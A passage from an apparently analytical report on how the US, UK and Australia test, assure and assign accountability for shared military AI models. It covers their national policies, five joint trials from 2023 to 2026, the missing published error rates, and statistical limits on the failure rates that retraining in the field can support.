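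The department has since cut back some of the independent testing on which such guidance depends. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether major systems work in realistic combat conditions, to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cut mainly reduces outside scrutiny. Hegseth's January 2026 order to realign all AI guidance also appears to cover the 2022 pathway and the toolkit, so a project team can no longer assume that either describes what its superiors expect.

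Testing remains official policy. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that scan intelligence and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", Richard and colleagues report. It now has fewer independent staff to carry out this work.

### One model, three countries

Suppose an American laboratory trains a vehicle-recognition model on US data. A British team retrains it to recognise a new armoured vehicle, and the retrained model alerts the crew of an Australian patrol aircraft to possible targets.

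| Country and role | What it must document | What its rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| United States: original model | Methods, data sources and design, so that staff can audit them | How much of this record the partners receive |
| United Kingdom: retraining | Where the data came from, known weaknesses, tests of old and new abilities, and a statement of ethical assurance for the imported model | How thoroughly to check Australia's intended use |
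| Australia: use on the aircraft | The risks, limitations and controls that the Accountable Officer accepts, and every handover | How much test evidence is enough, and how to get it from the partners |

British rules are stricter about AI received from partners than about AI shared with them. Under JSP 936, the RAISO must be satisfied that the American model and data meet UK policy before British forces use them, even if a British team will retrain the model. When the retrained model goes to Australia, the RAISO only "should" be satisfied, "as far as possible", that its use would be in line with that policy. The UK Ministry of Defence describes ethical and technical interoperability with partners as "a live discussion". Classification could also limit what the Australian officer learns about the model, because the British team must classify it at least as highly as its training data.

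Suppose that one evening the model labels a civilian bus as the new armoured vehicle. The crew reports the position and another unit attacks the bus. The error has at least three possible causes. The American photographs may have included too few buses. The British retraining may have damaged the model's ability to tell buses from armoured vehicles. Or the Australians may have used the model at dusk, although all the tests took place in daylight.

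Under Australian policy, the Accountable Officer is accountable for the outcome in each case, but only the decision to fly at dusk was clearly within Australian control. An officer who never received the American or British records could not have found the other faults. Britain requires that someone be clearly responsible for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data, but JSP 936 does not say whether a British official would be accountable for a foreign mission. The Australian policy binds only Australian officials, so it gives an inquiry in Canberra no power to question the laboratory or the retraining team. Despite these gaps, the people who ordered the attack still had their own legal duty to check that the target was military.

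The partners may also expect different checks by the crew. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, lists three official formulations of human control or judgement among Australia's coalition partners, from the United States, Britain and NATO. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI agents in a coalition network, where each national system has its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, and connecting the systems makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. A written handover could settle some of this in advance if it specified who retests the model after each change.

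### Doubts about whether the procedures work

In its October 2025 report, the UK ministry described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Every RAISO statement identified the supply of suitably qualified staff as the most significant challenge, and general policy was still being turned into guidance for particular uses. A January 2026 Imperial College London study of AI assurance across British defence and security found that organisations ranged from early adopters to beginners, and that skills shortages in government were driving demand for outside assurers.

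By its own assessment, the UK Ministry of Defence matches the level of governance in each organisation to that organisation's level of AI activity. It says that novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may need very senior approval. Its report doesn't give the number of systems under each risk rating or the number of projects stopped, so outsiders can't check whether governance matches activity. Demand for assurance is also likely to grow, because *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* commits the ministry's leaders to encouraging all personnel to use AI.

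Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the government implements its policies. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, but its cover note describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry itself judges whether they have done so. Transparency would therefore add more than another internal rule would. In December 2025, the ministry was considering refreshing its policy. Its ethics advisers, who had last met in February, asked that month to meet more often.

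A March 2026 article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, made a more basic criticism of Australia's policy, that it is thin on testing and compliance. The policy requires "robust Test and Evaluation" but doesn't specify a method, a minimum standard or an independent check. The department answers that its own Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre will develop ways to monitor compliance, while parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General provide outside oversight. Those outside bodies can investigate a failure, but they do not approve systems before use.

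Other critics doubt that human oversight works even where the rules require it. Cole and Wilkinson cite a non-AUKUS case, the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war. They describe reports that an algorithm identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the strike is not yet firm evidence about which safeguard failed.

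JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, an extra check by an expert when AI supports important or risky decisions. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that one AI system could let a small army team make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that pace, there would hardly be time for the check.

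## What the joint trials tested and what they left unproven

Since April 2023 the partners have held at least five sets of trials with shared AI. The trials showed that the three forces can exchange models, retrain them in the field and pass data between their systems. The official accounts contain very little about how often the models were wrong.

### Five trials in three years

Senior officials watched the first trial at Upavon airfield in Wiltshire on 28 April 2023. More than 70 military staff, civilians and contractors took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. They tested whether British and Australian drones could identify ground vehicles, including a British tank, a hired self-propelled gun and a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. During the flights, the teams retrained models to recognise new targets and shared the updated versions. The Australian Department of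 Defence (2023) reported that the teams also ran the models on one another's drones, which matters because a model trained on pictures from one aircraft's camera may do worse with another's.

In late 2023 the partners held the TORVICE trial at Cultana Training Area in South Australia to "identify and resolve vulnerabilities" in autonomous systems, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). Australian scientists interfered with unarmed British and American robotic ground vehicles as they attempted missions. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) gives the aim as testing whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected. Kimberly Sablon, then the US Department of Defense's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, called the work "rigorous red teaming",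 which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Of the five trials, TORVICE came closest to what an assurance team would ask for, because the testers were trying to make the vehicles fail.

The next trial was part of Project Convergence, the US-hosted exercise. *AUKUS Pillar II milestones hint at future integrated autonomous, artificial intelligence operations* (Oliver, 2024), a US military video, dates the trial to March 2024. The video's record gives the location as Camp Pendleton, California. Drones from the three countries flew together while an AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. In one sequence, one drone found opposing forces and another supplied detailed pictures. A uniformed "AI officer" then checked the information before a third drone made a simulated strike, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing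 Systems*.

The AI officer is the most concrete human safeguard in any of the trial accounts, but the demonstration does not show whether the officer examined targets before approving them.

News coverage made the results sound firmer than they were. McFall's Fox News article, *US, UK and Australia take next step in integrating AI defense systems* (2024), said the technology had "passed the test", although the official accounts don't give a pass mark. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* said more cautiously in August 2024 that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven". In December 2023, the ministers had announced that this would happen during 2024.

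At Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia in 2025, the partners used RAAIT systems in the air, on land and at sea against a mock amphibious landing in the Shoalwater Bay Training Area. The strikes were again simulated. During the same exercise, jointly developed models analysed sonobuoy data aboard an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft to help the crew find submarines. "AI is a helper, not a decider," said Wing Commander Kate Conroy, responsible AI lead at an air force innovation unit, in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

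The department says that the P-8A models let forces locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. It doesn't say how much faster, and a faster crew isn't necessarily more accurate. The crew may waste an hour on a whale that the model mistakes for a submarine, or stop looking when the model misses a real one. The project team tested new versions of the algorithms against each other, so it must have had some way of scoring them.

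The most recent AI trial was the Army Warfighting Experiment, held over three weeks on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that soldiers sent up to six drones at a time to look for targets in woodland, compared with two in earlier exercises. Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, praised the ability to retrain models in the field and exchange them "through common standards". These standards probably cover data and software, since the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a search for "common languages" between machines. A common format lets a British drone run an Australian model but does not ensure that the model works well.

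The British Army also reports that the three countries worked on agreeing rules for what a swarm may do, but it does not publish the rules. The experiment ended with assessed missions that tested the operators' effectiveness and the technical limits. Helmer and colleagues recommend this kind of joint test of people and software, and its scores would be more useful than anything the partners have released.

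### The missing figures

None of the official accounts of these trials gives an error rate, a count of failures or a measure of operators' performance. They describe the conditions only loosely, for example as "contested" or "representative". The ministries may well have better records, since their teams carried out evaluations at several of the trials. To use a trial as evidence in an assurance case, an official would need figures like these:

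| Trial | Figures an official would need |
|---|---|
| Upavon, 2023 | Right and wrong identifications of each vehicle type, before and after retraining, on each country's drones |
| TORVICE, 2023 | Missions attempted and completed under interference, and any weaknesses the engineers could not fix |
| Project Convergence, 2024 | Wrong targets that the models proposed, and the share that the AI officer caught |
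| Talisman Sabre, 2025 | Missed submarines and false alarms, for crews with and without the AI |
| Army Warfighting Experiment, 2026 | Scores from the assessed missions, by weather, terrain and number of drones |

Governments have good reason to keep some test results secret. An enemy who learned that a classifier fails in heavy rain would wait for heavy rain. But a ministry could publish how many tests a model had undergone, or whether it met a threshold set in advance, without revealing the conditions in which it fails.

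### Ten hours to retrain a model

After Project Convergence, Sablon said that the partners could collect data, train their AI, test and evaluate it, and adapt to unexpected threats in less than ten hours "at the edge", or close to the fighting. The remark comes from a US Department of Defense release of 9 August 2024, which Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted and McFall quoted. This speed has military value because an enemy can repaint its vehicles overnight. Sablon did not say how many tests fit into the ten hours, or what test result would rule out flying a retrained model.

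The number of tests limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim. As an illustration that does not describe how the partners test, suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

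For small failure rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the model fails no more than about 1% of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of about 0.1%. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

It is much harder to collect 3,000 independent pictures of a vehicle that nobody had photographed the day before than to run a model on them, which a computer can do well within ten hours. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds, but they all show the same vehicle in the same light. A model that gets the first picture right will probably get most of the others right, so they are closer to one test than to 3,000.

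Test flights are even scarcer. If a team spends five of its ten hours flying six drones at once on 20-minute flights, it will complete 90 flights. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3.3%. This bound is optimistic, because flights by six drones in the same rain over the same wood are not really independent.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. It rained almost continuously during the 2026 experiment on Salisbury Plain, so it was a useful test of models for wet woodland, but clean results there would not support any particular figure for a dry road in Queensland.

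A retrained model must be tested again, so the count of failure-free tests restarts at zero. The team can rerun the old pictures in minutes, but if it keeps adjusting the model until the model passes, it is in effect training on the test, and the 3/*n* rule no longer applies. The soldiers on Salisbury Plain improved their models by repeatedly identifying and confirming targets. That is a sensible way to train a model, but the same confirmations cannot also serve as independent tests of it.

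If retraining changed the model little and its scores on the old pictures barely moved, an engineer could reasonably argue that most of the earlier results still hold. The engineer would have to make that argument, and someone else would have to accept it, before the ten hours were up. A commander could also use a newly retrained model for a safer task while testing continues, such as choosing where a drone points its camera.

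*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that machine learning is more like a service to sustain than a product to buy. Sustaining it requires monitoring, which is difficult in war because nobody may ever find out whether a distant object identified as a tank was one.

Sharing increases the amount of testing needed. Sablon said that RAAIT allows any combination of the three countries' datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. If each country supplied only one dataset, one algorithm and one drone, there would be 27 combinations. Supporting the 1% claim separately for each combination would take 8,100 clean tests in total.

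### Why the partners test together

A model learns only from the examples its developers give it, and any one country's forces have photographed a limited range of vehicles and places. Sablon made this argument for sharing data in the Australian Department of Defence's account of Project Convergence (2024), saying that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its AI solely on US operational data. Training the vehicle classifier described earlier on Australian pictures of trucks in red dust and British pictures of trucks in mud could improve it in both settings.

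That depends on the quality of the shared data. Suppose British staff label a self-propelled gun as artillery and Australian staff label it as a tank, which it resembles. Combining their pictures would then give the model conflicting labels for the same type of vehicle. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), which predates AUKUS, describes coalition partners who judge the quality and value of one another's data and models before deciding how much to accept.

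Joint trials can also expose problems before a system goes into service. Shane Canney, of the Defence Science and Technology Group, said after TORVICE that learning how robotic vehicles react under attack helps engineers to improve them. Testers from another country may also look harder for faults, because they have less reason to protect a design that isn't theirs. They need to be able to run the other country's model first, so the exchanges at Upavon and on Salisbury Plain were a necessary step towards shared assurance. The trials are therefore valuable for trustworthiness, but more as preparation for gathering evidence than as evidence.

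### Unequal data and fast updates at sea

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, doubts that the partners will share data evenly. Writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs after the ministers announced the undersea project in May 2026, Mako warns that much of the sensor data may be classified, incomplete or available to only some of the partners. An Australian team might then receive an American model without the recordings needed to test it or retrain it for Australian waters. Mako also expects AI components to change faster than the partners can validate them, and notes that the three countries certify autonomous systems differently.

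The article is about uncrewed undersea vehicles, not the RAAIT trials. Mako calls the project's payloads AI-enabled, although the ministers' joint statement did not mention AI. The concern about updates still applies to any model the partners can retrain in ten hours.

Mako's other main concern is escalation. An autonomous vehicle in disputed waters might misread a signal and provoke a response before anyone could step in, and the governments might then struggle to establish whether the act was deliberate. The land and air trials offer limited reassurance. The AI officer at Project Convergence could check a target because the drones were in contact with a headquarters. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle may have to act without consulting anyone. In July 2025 the partners were still working on sound signals to give a large undersea vehicle its tasks, according to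 the Australian Department of Defence.

Mako wants the partners to agree on when such systems may operate without direct human oversight, and to set up rapid communication channels for incidents. For Australia, Mako also proposes an independent review mechanism within the defence force to assess high-risk systems before they enter service. Reviewers inside the force could see classified error rates that the public cannot, which would partly address the problem of secrecy. But they would still be part of the organisation that wants the system, so their independence would depend on whether they could refuse approval.

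### Demonstrations without agreed requirements

In a December 2026 brief for ASPI, Bryce Barros makes a different criticism of the trials. Barros wants the partners to start with a shared military problem rather than a technology, check whether existing equipment or tactics could solve it, and then use experiments to address any remaining gaps. Barros would give performance against agreed requirements more weight than the number of demonstrations.

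Officials tend to publicize how much activity took place. The Australian Department of Defence reports that Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises with uncrewed systems, tested around 30 capabilities with more than 200 participants in late 2025, but it does not report how many of the capabilities worked. The Australian Defence Ministers said on 19 October 2026, before the tests at that week's San Diego exercise had taken place, that the government would mark "a major milestone" there.

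Barros's complaint is about delivery, not ethics, but the remedy would also help with assurance, because testers need an agreed requirement before they can judge whether a model has passed. How much it helped would depend on how the partners wrote the requirement. For example, a classifier that labels every bus as a tank could meet a requirement to find 95% of tanks if there were no limit on false alarms.
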